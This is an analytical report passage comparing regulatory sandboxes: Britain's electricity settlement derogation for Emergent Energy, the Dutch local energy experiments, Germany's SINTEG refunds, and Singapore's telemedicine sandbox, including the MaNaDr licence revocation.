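Suppose a block has ten flats and solar panels on the roof. In one half-hour, the seven flats that buy from the on-site supplier use 7 units of electricity, and the three that have switched use 3. The panels generate 4 units, so the building draws the other 6 from the grid, and the main meter shows 6.

| Method | Units counted for the building's supplier | Units counted for outside suppliers | Total |
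|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Difference metering | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 | 6 |
| On-site aggregation (Emergent's method) | 7 − 4 = 3 | 3 | 6 |

Difference metering starts with the main meter reading and subtracts the readings for flats that have switched supplier. Emergent's method adds up the sub-meter readings for the flats that stayed and subtracts the solar power, without using the main meter. If the meters record everything, the two results must match. But Emergent's method lets outside suppliers treat their customers in the block like any others, without signing contracts with the building's supplier.

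The code also allowed a third method, which gives every flat and generator a settlement meter as if each were connected directly to the public grid. This avoids double counting, but residents lose the savings from using their own solar power inside the building.

### A derogation with time set aside for reform

Emergent applied to Ofgem's sandbox in August 2020, and Ofgem granted the derogation on 26 May 2021. Ofgem's list of sandboxes and Emergent's own account both date it to 14 March 2022, when Ofgem only reissued the derogation letter to correct a wrong reference number. The corrected letter, *Sandbox derogation from the Balancing and Settlement Code* (2022), confirms that the trial dates had not changed.

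The letter listed eleven clauses of the code and its supporting documents that suppliers in the trial did not have to follow. All other rules still applied. Emergent therefore knew from the start which text a permanent rule would have to change and which body was responsible for it. Elexon assessed the application, received quarterly reports on the trial and later ran the working group that examined the proposed rule. The panel that oversees the code then made a recommendation, and Ofgem made the decision.

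The trial could last two years, or three if someone proposed a permanent change to the code. Without a proposal, the sites had to go back to the old arrangements, so Emergent had a strong reason to propose a change before the two years were up. Emergent could draft the change and submit it to the formal process itself, whereas a financial firm in South Korea can only ask an authority to act.

Emergent had not signed the code, so it could propose the change only because the panel designated it as a proposer. The panel can also designate organisations that are not in a sandbox. In September 2024 it designated a trade body, the Association for Decentralised Energy, to propose an unrelated change to Elexon's own role, according to Ofgem's *BSC P481 decision letter* (2025).

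Emergent could therefore have asked to propose its rule without a trial. Emergent Energy's *BSC Sandbox Evaluation Report* (2026) says that the company's discussions with Elexon and Ofgem led to the view that live evidence would make a much stronger case. The sandbox supplied that evidence and kept the company in business while it waited.

### Sixteen months for one rule

The proposed rule, known as P455, went through these steps:

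| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2023 | Emergent proposes the rule |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | The working group meets six times |
| 9 May 2024 | The code panel unanimously backs the rule |
| 17 September 2024 | Ofgem approves it |
| 24 September 2024 | The rule takes effect |
| 25 September 2024 | Last possible day of the derogation |

*BSC Change Report* (Macsween, 2024), a monthly update from Elexon, lists the starting date as 8 June 2023, when the panel accepted Emergent as proposer. It also lists a target of 27 June 2024 for the rule to take effect. Ofgem missed that target, taking four months to decide after it received the final report.

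The process took almost 16 months, but the derogation allowed only 12 for it. Emergent had just enough time because it made its proposal about four months before the two-year trial ended. If it had waited until the end of the trial and the process had taken as long, the rule would have arrived in January 2025, about four months after the derogation expired. Ofgem could vary the terms in writing, so it could probably have avoided a gap, but the standard terms did not guarantee enough time.

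Missing the deadline would have done residents little direct harm. Elexon's assessment of the application, *BSC Sandbox Final Report for Emergent Energy* (2021), included a plan for reversing the trial. The main meters stayed in place throughout, so the building's supplier could go back to using their readings at any time. The outside suppliers would then have had to make the contracts that difference metering requires. Ofgem could credibly insist on an end date because enforcing it would not have cut off a service that people depended on, whereas closing South Korea's mobile notices would have.

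Emergent kept no special terms and has worked under the same code as its competitors since September 2024. Any private network can now use the new method for homes and small businesses. The rule still excludes larger businesses because the working group thought those businesses could negotiate with suppliers more easily.

### What about 165 customers could show

Emergent had asked to include up to 10,000 customers. Elexon considered this acceptable, but the panel cut the limit to 2,000 because it worried that an error on the larger scale could exceed the threshold for a formal dispute. The trial covered only about 165 customers, with 108 on the network in a Gateshead tower block and 57 in three low-rise blocks in Nottingham.

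When the trial began, around 80 customers at these sites were already buying from outside suppliers. Emergent Energy does not make clear whether they are among the 165. Their existence is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that since 2011 the old rules had prevented any domestic customer on a private network from switching.

The likely explanation is that outside suppliers were serving these residents without making the correction the code required. Settlement was charging the councils that ran the networks for power that other companies had sold. Elexon accepted in 2021 that outside suppliers appeared not to be making the proper arrangements. Ofgem's claim that nobody had switched may therefore be true only of switches that followed the official procedure. The new method corrected faulty accounts at the trial sites, but there is less evidence that it let residents switch supplier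 who previously could not.

In 2021, two respondents to Elexon's consultation, both from the metering industry, asked whether Ofgem should enforce the existing rules instead of granting an exemption. Elexon agreed there was a breach and said anyone could pursue it through the usual channels, but argued that the permitted methods might not be in the interests of household customers. This was reasonable, because enforcement would have required the outside suppliers to take on all the contracts, and some might have stopped serving the flats.

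The trial provided little evidence about switching suppliers. The risk of miscounting is greatest when a customer changes supplier, so Elexon had supported the larger limit to get as many switches as possible. Emergent's evaluation does not include the number of residents who switched during the trial.

The evidence on accuracy is also hard to check. Emergent presented its results to the working group in late 2023 or early 2024, and Ofgem concluded that the method produced results equivalent to difference metering. Emergent's evaluation cites this conclusion as confirmation that the trial succeeded. Neither document gives the meter readings or the size of any error. The evaluation is dated 18 February 2026, 17 months after the rule took effect, so Ofgem could not have relied on it.

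Ofgem did not need much evidence for its central finding, because the two methods give the same answer whenever the meters are complete. It also judged the contracts unnecessary, which it could see from the rules and from the fact that no one used them. The trial counts as regulatory learning because a general rule changed and Ofgem cited the test among its reasons. It is less certain whether residents have benefited. Emergent refers to an estimated "hundreds of thousands" of people on private networks who can now switch, but does not say how many have. The new rule created a central register of sites that use the method, which could help show how widely networks have adopted it.

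### The network companies' late objection

On 9 May 2024, the day of the panel's final vote, the Energy Networks Association, which represents the companies that run the public grid, emailed a letter opposing the rule as it stood. Six days later, an observer from one of those companies, Electricity North West, made the case against it to a different panel, which oversees a separate code on network charges. The minutes, published by DCUSA (2024), the organisation behind that code, record three concerns: privately managed sub-meters could make settlement less accurate, the bodies responsible for the two codes had not worked together enough, and the charging code would have to change too.

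The block of ten flats illustrates the concern about accuracy. Suppose the corridor lights use half a unit and have no sub-meter, so the main meter now shows 6.5 units. Under difference metering, the building's supplier is responsible for 3.5 units, so it has a reason to find out where the extra power went. Under Emergent's method, the sub-meters still give 3 units, and no supplier pays directly for the missing half unit. The error would hardly matter in one building, but it could become significant if thousands of networks used the method and some kept poor records.

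Ofgem was satisfied that the working group had already dealt with most of the association's points. The new register and audits under the code were meant to limit the risk from unmetered power. Of the four network companies that had answered the earlier consultation, only one had opposed the method, and it changed its mind after talks with Elexon and Emergent. The code panel expressed "disquiet" that the association had bypassed the normal procedure. The panel for the charging code declined to intervene, because network companies would still receive settlement data and the people responsible for its accuracy would decide on the rule.

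Emergent calls the objections "unwarranted" and implies a commercial motive. Ofgem's account supports Emergent's complaint about the timing but does not establish a motive. The metering respondents had also raised the risk of unmetered power in 2021, three years before the association's letter. The network companies were also partly right about charges. Ofgem accepted that the metering rule could go ahead on its own, but Emergent acknowledges that the question of network charges is still unresolved.

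### What the process cost Emergent

The most disruptive part of the trial was a "proving test", in which Emergent had to show that its sub-meters agreed with the main meter. In Gateshead, the main meter also recorded the power used by about 60 flats with outside suppliers. Emergent could have installed new meters for these flats, but its method was meant to avoid such work. Instead, Emergent temporarily cut off their electricity so that the main meter recorded only the flats in the trial.

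Emergent Energy describes the test as hugely expensive and invasive, and argues that regulators should use simple tests for simple proposals. The complaint about the burden is fair, especially as it fell on residents who were not Emergent's customers. But the test addressed the main technical objection to the method, which was that some power might bypass the sub-meters. It might have cost less at a site where few residents had outside suppliers, or where those residents already had suitable meters.

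The wait was a more serious threat to the business, which depended entirely on one change to the code. Emergent says it was "essentially uninvestable" while the proposal was under review, but in the same evaluation Emergent also says the derogation gave investors confidence. Both may be true if investors liked the regulator's support but would not commit money until the rule was permanent. The process took about four years from application to reform.

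The derogation did let Emergent keep working with potential customers, and the company closed deals on several projects soon after the rule changed. The best documented project is in the London borough of Hackney. According to the Local Government Association's *Hackney Light and Power and Emergent Energy*, the council is paying £1.96 million to bring solar power to more than 400 homes on three estates, over twice as many homes as in the trial. Installation began in early 2025.

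Ofgem approved a metering rule that anyone could use, not Emergent's business, but the association calls the company's model "Ofgem-approved". The CFPB had the same problem with Payactiv.

Emergent wants future firms to get larger trials and longer exemptions as a reward for the risk they take. A higher customer limit would not have helped Emergent, which used only about 8% of its limit. The panel had discussed a possible objection from competitors that the derogation gave Emergent an unfair advantage, and concluded that the customer limit kept any advantage small. Granting Emergent's request would weaken that protection. Emergent's complaint about delay is more persuasive, because a faster decision would help the innovator without keeping rivals out for longer.

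### The second trial, on network charges

Emergent's other derogation concerns the fixed charges that pay for the public grid. The local network company collects this charge from outside suppliers for each resident who buys from them, even though the resident is connected to the building's private network. Under the trial method, the company gives an equal amount back to the operator of the private network. If three residents have switched and the charge is 20p a day, the company collects 60p a day from their suppliers and returns 60p to the operator.

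An industry working group had already considered and dropped this idea. Ofgem allowed a trial in January 2023, with Northern Powergrid as the partner and the same limit of 2,000 customers. The trial was to last two years, but in November 2024 Ofgem (2024) extended it to four, partly so that Emergent could test the rebate alongside the new metering rule. It can run until May 2027.

This extension has looser terms than the metering trial had. Emergent got a third year of the metering trial only because it had proposed a permanent rule. It got two more years for the rebate without proposing one, on the grounds that it needed more time to test. At the end, Northern Powergrid or another participating network company can propose a change to the charging code. If none does, the sites must go back to the old arrangements, unless Ofgem varies the terms again. By then, Emergent's temporary exemption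 from the charging rules will have lasted longer than the metering exemption.

### Why few firms have followed this route

Ofgem opened its sandbox in February 2017. Its *Insights from running the regulatory sandbox* (2018) reports that most firms did not arrive with a specific rule that blocked them, although Ofgem had expected them to. In the first two rounds, 67 firms or projects expressed interest and Ofgem granted seven sandboxes. Many applicants did not know which rules applied to them, and most could go ahead once Ofgem had explained what was allowed. Others wanted Ofgem to reassure their investors that the business faced no regulatory problems.

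Some applicants faced a real obstacle that Ofgem could not remove. The rule blocking them was often in an industry code that Ofgem did not directly control, or in several codes and licences at once. Applicants also wanted to start lasting businesses, but Ofgem was offering trials that had to end within two years. Ofgem recognised this conflict in 2018 but thought it might have no solution, since changing a rule for everyone takes more thought than exempting one firm.

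The metering trial shows how a scheme can partly resolve this problem. Ofgem's *Energy Regulation Sandbox* explains that two electricity codes, including the one Emergent needed to change, now allow their own derogations. Under the settlement code, a successful trial can lead directly to a proposal for a permanent rule, with extra time to consider it. The firm still has no guarantee that Ofgem will approve the rule, but it knows whom it has to persuade and by when.

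Only a few firms have used the redesigned scheme. Ofgem's list contains five sandboxes granted between February 2021 and January 2023, two of them to Emergent. In 2024 Ofgem described the metering trial as the first to go all the way through the settlement code's sandbox to permanent reform. One success cannot show how often trials lead to reform, and Emergent had a relatively easy case to make because it asked for a narrow technical change that would help residents use a right they already had.

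The route also works only for rules in the codes. Emergent now wants the government to update the rules on who may supply electricity without a licence, which it calls "utterly anachronistic". Those rules are in secondary legislation that the energy department is responsible for, so neither the code panel nor Ofgem can change them.

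## Local energy experiments in the Netherlands and Germany

Emergent began its trial with one metering method and a list of the clauses that blocked it. The Dutch government instead invited groups of residents in 2015 to design their own local electricity schemes, and exempted them from parts of the national Electricity Act. It wanted to find out whether the act needed to apply in full to small renewable projects. After two evaluations the government still had no answer, and a new Energy Act replaced the old law on 1 January 2026.

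### What the decree allowed

Under Dutch law, only a designated operator may run a public electricity network, that operator may not generate or sell power, and anyone who sells power to households needs a licence. A 2015 decree, the *Besluit experimenten decentrale duurzame elektriciteitsopwekking* (Staatsblad, 2015), let the economics minister lift these restrictions for energy cooperatives and homeowners' associations.

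An association could apply for one of two kinds of exemption. Under the "project network" exemption, it ran the wires on a single site with up to 500 customers and one connection to the public grid, and took over most of the grid operator's legal duties there. Under the "large experiment" exemption, it generated power and sold it to up to 10,000 customers who stayed on the public grid. Both exemptions required customers to be members of the association and came with a supply licence.

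An exemption could last up to ten years, more than three times the limit for Emergent's metering trial. The minister could extend it for a "reasonable" period if the law still gave the project no other way to continue and closing it would be unreasonable, or if its equipment would take more than ten years to depreciate. Slow lawmaking could therefore lengthen an exemption, as in South Korea's technology sandbox.

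The decree also required applicants to plan for the end of their projects. The minister had to turn down any association that had not made adequate arrangements to hand its network duties to the ordinary operator and its supply duties to a licensed company when the project ended.

### Twenty applications, five running projects

Associations could apply for exemptions until 2018. They submitted 20 applications, according to a letter from the state secretary to parliament (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Stimulering duurzame energieproductie*, 2021). The government rejected three, three associations gave up their exemptions before using them, and 14 still held one. Only five of the 14 had started, all of them project networks.

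RVO, the agency that granted the exemptions, reports higher figures in its interim evaluation, *Tussentijdse evaluatie Besluit experimenten decentrale duurzame elektriciteitsopwekking* (2025), with 19 exemptions granted and ten projects running. Nobody could have obtained a new exemption in the meantime, and RVO still lists 14 holders, so the 19 probably includes exemptions that associations had given up. That would still leave two exemptions unexplained. Most exemptions run for ten years, but the one for Republica Papaverweg in Amsterdam runs for 20.

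*Evaluatie Experimenten decentrale duurzame elektriciteitsopwekking* (van der Heijden, Nakken and colleagues, 2021) found that money was the main obstacle. The scheme offered no subsidy, and a project could save money mainly by avoiding connection charges or building its wires cheaply. An exemption was therefore worthwhile almost exclusively for new networks.

Several applicants had also expected not to pay energy tax on power that members supplied to each other. But the exemption covered the Electricity Act, not tax law, and some associations received large demands for unpaid tax. By 2024 two project networks were in court with the tax authority, and RVO thought the outcome could decide whether they survived.

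### The work that residents did not want

Van der Heijden and her or his colleagues came from three consultancies that the ministry had hired.

They read the projects' files and interviewed people from eight of them: three that were running, two that had not yet used their exemption and three that had withdrawn. RVO helped to choose the projects. They also questioned network operators and the tax authority, among others, and discussed their findings with about ten participants and experts. For the interim evaluation, RVO's own staff surveyed 12 of the 14 exemption holders in 2024, in person where possible. The holders complained freely, even though RVO had granted their exemptions.

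The exemption took little paperwork, and in 2021 holders spent no more time on it on average than the government had estimated. Acting as an energy company took more work. Associations found that billing systems modelled on those of professional suppliers did not suit them. Schoonschip, in Amsterdam, could not trade power by the quarter-hour because of the volume of data. At Republica, the property developer worked almost full time on a supplier's tasks, which nobody had intended.

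Operating the networks also caused unexpected problems. A municipality connected its charging posts to one project network, and the association became liable for the drivers' electricity. Its board had not realised that it needed to register its cables. Another network's smart meters sent their readings over a mobile standard that telecoms companies are phasing out, so its mostly volunteer board had to find a replacement.

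Several people told van der Heijden and colleagues that they would rather not be responsible for preventing congestion and voltage loss or for keeping the supply reliable. The evaluators also doubted that the associations fully understood these risks or had done enough to cover them.

Taking part seemed to make members more interested in their energy supply, but most wanted someone else to take care of it. At Kleine Duinvallei, most residents are students who live there temporarily. Boards depend largely on retirees from the energy industry and struggle to find successors. Schoonschip is an exception, where residents join working groups and take an interest in the community.

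Large experiments leave the wires to the network operator, so they depend on its cooperation. Four of them wanted a group contract for transporting electricity, with tariffs that would reward households for using the grid flexibly. Two operators, Stedin and Enexis, seemed interested, but operators may offer only contracts provided for in the energy codes, which include no group contract for small users. When Emergent met a similar obstacle in Britain, it could propose a code change itself, whereas the Dutch cooperatives were waiting for the operators and the energy regulator, the ACM, neither of which had the idea on its agenda.

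A policy rule from the ACM (2025) allows exemptions from the codes where one of their rules has undesirable effects in an individual case, but only for a fixed term. An exemption would therefore give the cooperatives a second temporary arrangement.

The four also estimated that they needed €700,000 to €800,000 in investment, partly to hire a project manager. They were surprised that they could find no funding while €166 million was available for energy hubs for businesses.

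### Why the evaluators reached no conclusion

The decree required each association to report within four years and three months on whether its project had raised the share of renewable energy, whether it had significantly reduced the load on the grid, and how satisfied its customers were. Assessing the change in grid load requires a baseline, but nobody had measured one. Often this was impossible because the homes and their connections did not exist before the project.

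RVO acknowledges that the projects had no control group of similar new homes with ordinary connections. Suppose a new block of 40 homes with a shared battery never draws more than 50 kilowatts from the grid. Unless someone also measured a similar block with ordinary connections, they couldn't tell whether the battery had lowered the peak from 70 kilowatts or from 52.

When RVO first tried to evaluate the scheme, in 2019, the associations' reports varied too much in quality for any quantitative analysis. In 2021 only five small projects were running, and none was a large experiment. Some associations had changed their plans after talking to network operators and then had little or no need for an exemption. Van der Heijden and colleagues could not rule out that others had included a private network in their plans to qualify. If so, the projects reflect what the decree rewarded more than what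 residents wanted to build.

The state secretary told parliament that the evaluation supported no conclusion on whether to loosen the rules. That was a reasonable reading of the figures, but the interviews gave fairly clear reasons to keep the ban on private networks. The benefits seemed limited, several participants did not want the duties, and associations could use storage and other new technology without an exemption if a network operator or another energy company took responsibility for it. The ministry could have kept the ban and published those reasons, which would have counted as regulatory learning.

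The evaluators recommended a larger study later and advised deciding immediately which consumption and tariff data the projects should collect for it. RVO's evaluation covers more projects but also relies on interviews.

### The successor decree

By the time of the 2021 evaluation, the government had dropped its plan for a wider scheme. The draft decree would have opened the scheme to network operators, suppliers and other companies, and extended it to gas. Cooperatives without their own network could have supplied up to 100,000 connections. The draft set no end date and, in principle, no limit on the number of exemptions. Applicants would have designed their own tests, and the minister would have decided case by case which rules to waive.

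The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on draft legislation, concluded that the draft decree provided for neither a proper experiment nor a proper exemption (Raad van State, 2020). It said a decree creating an experiment should itself set out the alternative rule, the reason for trying it, the length of the test and the criteria for judging it. The explanatory note expressed only the hope that departing from the rules would benefit the energy transition.

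An exemption must still protect the interest that the waived rule protects. A minister should therefore waive a rule on security of supply only if supply would remain secure, and the draft did not guarantee this.

The Raad van State also saw tension with EU law, which requires member states to have designated network operators. An association that ran its own wires would have to meet the EU's duties for operators if it counted as one, and otherwise EU law might not let it run the wires at all. The draft left such questions open until someone applied.

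The Raad van State suggested instead defining each experiment in the decree and adding new ones over time. The minister, Eric Wiebes, replied in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Wijziging van de Elektriciteitswet 1998 en van de Gaswet (voortgang energietransitie)* (2020) that nobody could know in advance what ideas would come up. He added that the Raad van State had not raised this objection to the 2015 decree. The cabinet nevertheless dropped the draft in October 2020. It expected the Energy Act to take effect in early 2022, too soon for new trials to inform it, and thought that new EU rules had probably met part of the need.

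Wiebes's point about unforeseen ideas was reasonable, but the existing projects were all of two types, and the Raad van State had named both as experiments that a decree could define. Common criteria would also have made the projects' results easier to compare. The argument about timing proved wrong because the Energy Act came four years late. A narrower scheme might have produced results before lawmakers settled the text.

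### What the Energy Act changed

Staatsblad (2025) set 1 January 2026 as the starting date for most of the act. The research organisation TNO (2023) explains that the act focuses on activities and not on the kinds of organisation that carry them out. An association therefore has to look at each thing it does:

| Activity | Old law, without an exemption | Energy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Owning solar panels or wind turbines together | Lawful | Lawful |
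| Supplying members without a licence | Prohibited | Lawful for energy communities, with a limit of 500 members |
| Sharing power among customers of one supplier | Possible if the supplier offered it | The same, now written into the act |
| Running a private network as an energy community | Prohibited | No provision for it |

The row on sharing is based on a 2025 paper from the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, in which one parliamentary group asked for experiments that would let people share electricity while choosing their own suppliers.

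RVO expected the large experiments to fit under the act without major changes. The act's limit on members could still restrict their growth, since the exemption allowed up to 10,000 customers. A cooperative that outgrew the limit would need a licence or a licensed partner. The four large experiments have used their exemptions to prepare for the new law. In a joint project called Local4Local, they are working out how members can supply each other at cost price plus a very small margin, based on an Austrian model.

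Project networks have no such path. EU law did not require this, because the 2019 electricity directive lets member states give citizens' energy communities the right to own and run distribution networks. The Dutch government left that option out of the draft act it published in December 2020, four months before the first full evaluation appeared, so the evaluators' findings cannot explain the original choice. The wider rights for energy communities came largely from the same directive, so they do not count as lessons from the Dutch trials either.

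The 2020 draft had a transitional clause that kept existing exemptions in force, so the networks would not have to stop on the day the act took effect. But in January 2025, RVO was still asking whether the act's transitional clause was sufficient for the experiments to continue. Ten-year exemptions granted from 2015 to 2018 expire between 2025 and 2028, and RVO writes that the associations must then stop running their own networks. The old decree's power to extend an exemption would help them only if it remained in force after the law it was based on ended.

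Two project networks, Republica and Zeuven Heuvels, already wanted to look into stopping in 2024 because the burdens outweighed the benefits. RVO did not know how they could transfer their cables to the network operator. The entry test in the 2015 decree should have prevented this, but the ACM had told the 2021 evaluators that the technical and administrative arrangements for ending projects were missing or inadequate. Transferring the cables would also not complete a handover, because the operators' central register lists only a project network's main connection and not the individual homes.

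Residents still need electricity when an exemption ends. If no operator is ready to take over, the government will find it hard to refuse an extension, even for associations that would rather stop.

### Refunds in Germany's SINTEG programme

Germany's SINTEG programme, which funded smart-grid trials in five large regions from 2017, offered participants refunds rather than permission to run their own networks. Ordinary German network charges can make it expensive to use electricity flexibly. A factory that runs its machines harder on a windy day may help the grid but also set a new peak in its electricity use and pay a higher charge for it. Under an ordinance of June 2017, participants could claim back certain extra costs caused by a trial, minus any financial benefits they had gained from it.

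The ordinance lapsed in mid-2022. This kind of relief is easier to end than a Dutch exemption, because a factory can return to its old schedule when the refunds stop, while residents on a project network still need someone to operate it. But regulators learn less from refunds about how firms would behave under a new rule. The ordinance compensated participants only for losses, so they had little reason to be more flexible than their trial required.

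## Telemedicine in Singapore: from sandbox to licence

Singapore's health ministry planned from the start to license telemedicine after its sandbox, whereas the Dutch government still did not know after two evaluations whether its energy experiments justified changing the law. The ministry announced its plan when it opened the sandbox in April 2018, and licensing took effect in June 2023. Less than 18 months later, the ministry revoked the licence of a clinic belonging to MaNaDr, one of the sandbox's 11 participants, after finding that the clinic's doctors had held a very large number of video calls lasting a minute or less.

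### A service that needed no licence

Singapore's old law licensed healthcare by type of premises, such as clinics and hospitals, as the Ministry of Health explains in *Phase 2 of Healthcare Services Act to Start on 26 June 2023* (2023). It did not cover video consultations, so the sandbox had no licensing rule to waive and no exemption that could later become permanent. The help it gave participants was closest to advice. They accepted safety and data conditions that other telemedicine firms did not face, and in return they helped the ministry work out the future rules and could display a sandbox logo.

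The first two participants were WhiteCoat and RingMD, according to the Ministry of Health's *MOH Launches First Regulatory Sandbox to Support Development of Telemedicine* (2018). RingMD charged S$20 for a video call with a doctor, delivered any medicine to the patient's home and sent medical certificates for sick leave electronically. MyDoc, Doctor Anywhere, Speedoc and MaNaDr joined on 7 September 2018, according to a law firm's article published by Conventus Law (2018). MaNaDr offered house calls as well as teleconsultations.

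### What the ministry found

The ministry closed the sandbox in February 2021. In *Voluntary Listing of Direct Telemedicine Service Providers* (2021), it reported that the 11 providers had carried out over 40,000 teleconsultations "with no major patient safety issues or complaints reported". It did not define "major" or give separate results for each provider.

The Saw Swee Hock School of Public Health (2025), part of the National University of Singapore, describes a further check that compared telemedicine patients with patients who had seen a doctor in person but were about as likely to choose telemedicine. Emergency visits and hospital stays were no worse in the telemedicine group. The school does not give the number of patients or the size of any difference, so it is unclear how much extra harm the comparison could have missed.

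Emergency visits and hospital stays are sensible measures of clinical safety but poor measures of unjustified sick leave. A healthy person who gets a certificate after a 30-second call is unlikely to end up in hospital the following week, so the call would look like safe care in this comparison.

During the tests, doctors learned to use live video to confirm a patient's identity and look for visible symptoms, and to ask for the patient's exact location at the start in case they had to send an ambulance. The ministry put these lessons into an online course in March 2020, and more than 6,200 people had completed it by February 2021.

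Some of the lessons later became binding. By January 2025, the ministry was treating a failure to use video with first-time patients as a breach. The school credits the sandbox with informing the licensing regulations, so this counts as regulatory learning. The sandbox influenced the content of the rules, but the ministry had already planned to license telemedicine.

### Twenty-eight months between sandbox and licence

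Licensing came later than expected. In 2018 the law firm's article gave 2019 as the date for the new healthcare law, and RingMD expected licensing in 2020. When the ministry closed the sandbox, it was aiming for 2022. The law firm had also expected the sandbox to continue until participants could get licences, but the ministry closed it 28 months before they could.

| Period | What applied to teleconsultation providers |
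|---|---|
| April 2018 to February 2021 | No licence for the service; extra conditions for the 11 sandbox participants |
| February 2021 to June 2023 | No licence for the service; a voluntary list for providers that promised to follow the ministry's measures |
| From 26 June 2023 | A licence with specific approval for remote care |

Nearly 500 providers were on the list by 22 February 2021. To join, a provider had to put its doctors through the online course, set up procedures such as identity checks and follow-up care, and declare that it complied. The ministry's announcement does not mention any inspection before listing.

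The list was voluntary, but providers had a financial reason to join. From April 2021, only listed providers could offer government subsidies, or claim from patients' medical savings accounts, for video follow-ups of chronic conditions. A provider that sold one-off consultations for coughs and colds had much less to lose by staying off the list.

The 2023 licence applied to both former sandbox participants and newcomers, so any participant still offering teleconsultations had to meet the full rules. It covers doctors who offer teleconsultations and organisations that engage doctors to do so. According to the Ministry of Health's *Licensing Telemedicine Service under HCSA*, companies that only supply the software do not need a licence.

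### More than 100,000 very short calls

MaNaDr had grown large before it needed a licence. Its parent company, Mobile-health Network Solutions, reported nearly 100,000 teleconsultation activities a month as of May 2023 in its share prospectus, *Form F-1* (2024), citing a market-research report it had commissioned. The company's *APAC Telehealth Leader MNDR Expects Revenue Growth in H12024 vs H12023* (2024) gives an average of about 119,000 a month for the second half of 2023, almost double that of a year earlier.

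Complaints from the public led the Ministry of Health to investigate MaNaDr Clinic, the subsidiary that held the licence. On 16 August 2024 it ordered the clinic to stop teleconsultations. The ministry's *MaNaDr Clinic Instructed to Stop Provision of Outpatient Medical Services via Teleconsultation* (2024) reported that more than 100,000 video calls in a sampled month had lasted a minute or less, and the shortest had lasted one second. More than 1,500 patients had received medical certificates on five or more occasions in a month, and one had received 19. Some doctors' notes were almost empty, while others were too detailed for such short calls.

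The ministry did not say which month it sampled or publish the total number of calls. If the total was close to the late-2023 average of 119,000, more than four-fifths of the calls were this short. The share could be lower if the clinic had grown by then, or higher if the company's average includes calls handled by other clinics on its app.

Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, told parliament in January 2025 that a short call might be appropriate for a regular patient or a follow-up, as Lee Li Ying reports in *MOH investigates 8 telehealth providers for lapses*. MaNaDr's basic price included five chat messages, so doctors could also have gathered some information in writing. But the repeated certificates and poor notes make it unlikely that these reasons explain most of the short calls.

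In October the ministry referred 41 of the clinic's doctors to the Singapore Medical Council, which disciplines doctors (Ministry of Health, *Regulatory Action Against MaNaDr Clinic and Doctors Involved In Potential Professional Misconduct*, 2024). Thirteen of them had also held public-sector jobs, and most of these had taken MaNaDr calls while on duty there. Public employers dismissed seven. The council was still reviewing cases in January 2025 and does not appear to have published an outcome since.

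The Ministry of Health revoked MaNaDr Clinic's licence on 20 December 2024, citing "an entrenched culture of disregard" for ethical and clinical standards (Ministry of Health, *Revocation of MaNaDr Clinic Pte Ltd's Licence to Provide Outpatient Medical Services*, 2024). The clinic also had to stop seeing patients in person.

### The company's reply

Four days later, the parent company told investors that most of the clinic's online patients were already using other clinics in its network. Its teleconsultation revenue had recovered to about 55% of its earlier peak, according to Mobile-health Network Solutions' *Form 6-K* (2024).

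In April 2025 MaNaDr's chief executive, Siaw Tung Yeng, said that MaNaDr acknowledged the ministry's findings. When reporters asked why nobody had noticed the problem sooner, he replied that the clinic was effectively independent and managed itself. Mothership's *MaNaDr sets 1-minute requirement for teleconsultations before MC can be issued* (2025) describes the new measures he announced. A call would have to last at least a minute before a doctor could issue a medical certificate. MaNaDr would also record the audio of every consultation and vet new doctors and clinics more strictly.

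The ministry responded a week later in *Clarifications on Claims Made by MaNaDr* (2025). It pointed out that Siaw had been responsible for the clinic's daily management and clinical oversight, which undermines his explanation. It also warned that a consultation longer than a minute was not necessarily adequate. The new minimum rules out the calls that had attracted attention, but a doctor can meet it with a 61-second call.

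Other licensed clinics kept holding consultations on MaNaDr's app. Lee (2024), in *Telehealth platform MaNaDr's licence to be revoked by MOH*, reports that they were doing so in September 2024, and Goh (2025), in *MaNaDr must ensure regulatory compliance regardless of its corporate structure*, reports that they still were in April 2025. Goh puts the network at 700 clinics, while Siaw said 50 to 100 were using the telemedicine service.

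Under the licensing rules, each clinic is responsible for its own consultations, but the app's owner can influence consultations at every clinic on it. The one-minute minimum, for example, applies across the platform. If the app's design or prices encourage hurried calls, closing one clinic does not remove the cause. The ministry did say it would audit other providers, particularly those using platforms like MaNaDr's.

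The parent company's revenue fell 45.3% to $7.7 million in the year to June 2025, according to Reuters' *Mobile-Health Network Solutions Reports FY2025 Revenue of $7.7 Million* (2025). The company attributed the fall to a "strategic exit" from its older clinic business, a phrase that plays down the loss of a licence.

### What a small test can show

The ministry's figures for the sandbox and for MaNaDr Clinic measure different things:

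| | Sandbox | MaNaDr Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 11 | 1 |
| Period | About 34 months | One undated month |
| What the ministry counted | All sandbox teleconsultations | Video calls of a minute or less |
| Number | Over 40,000 | Over 100,000 |

The ministry published no call lengths for the sandbox. Calls may have been longer then, or some may have been just as short without anyone complaining. MaNaDr's conduct during the sandbox is also unknown, so the figures cannot show that it got worse.

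The sandbox averaged about 1,200 consultations a month, or a little over 100 per provider. This average is rough, because firms joined at different times and demand probably rose during the pandemic. Even so, a typical participant handled three or four consultations a day, while MaNaDr Clinic later had more than 3,000 very short ones a day.

A test with 40,000 consultations can detect common harms but may miss rare ones. When no serious event occurs in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For this test, that limit is 3 in 40,000, assuming the ministry would have heard of every serious event. A provider with 100,000 consultations a month could have seven or eight serious events a month, which would still be consistent with the test result.

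The test provides much less evidence about how companies behave. Doctors at the same company share its prices, targets and managers, so thousands of their calls are not independent observations of the company's conduct. The relevant sample is the 11 companies. Even if all 11 behaved well and were a random sample of the industry, as many as 24% of the industry's companies could be badly run, because a sample of 11 would then include no badly run companies about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

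The 11 participants were not a random sample either. They had agreed to work closely with the ministry and hoped to move smoothly to a licence. They handled a few calls a day, so they had little to gain by rushing. A larger sandbox would have included more consultations but might not have changed these incentives.

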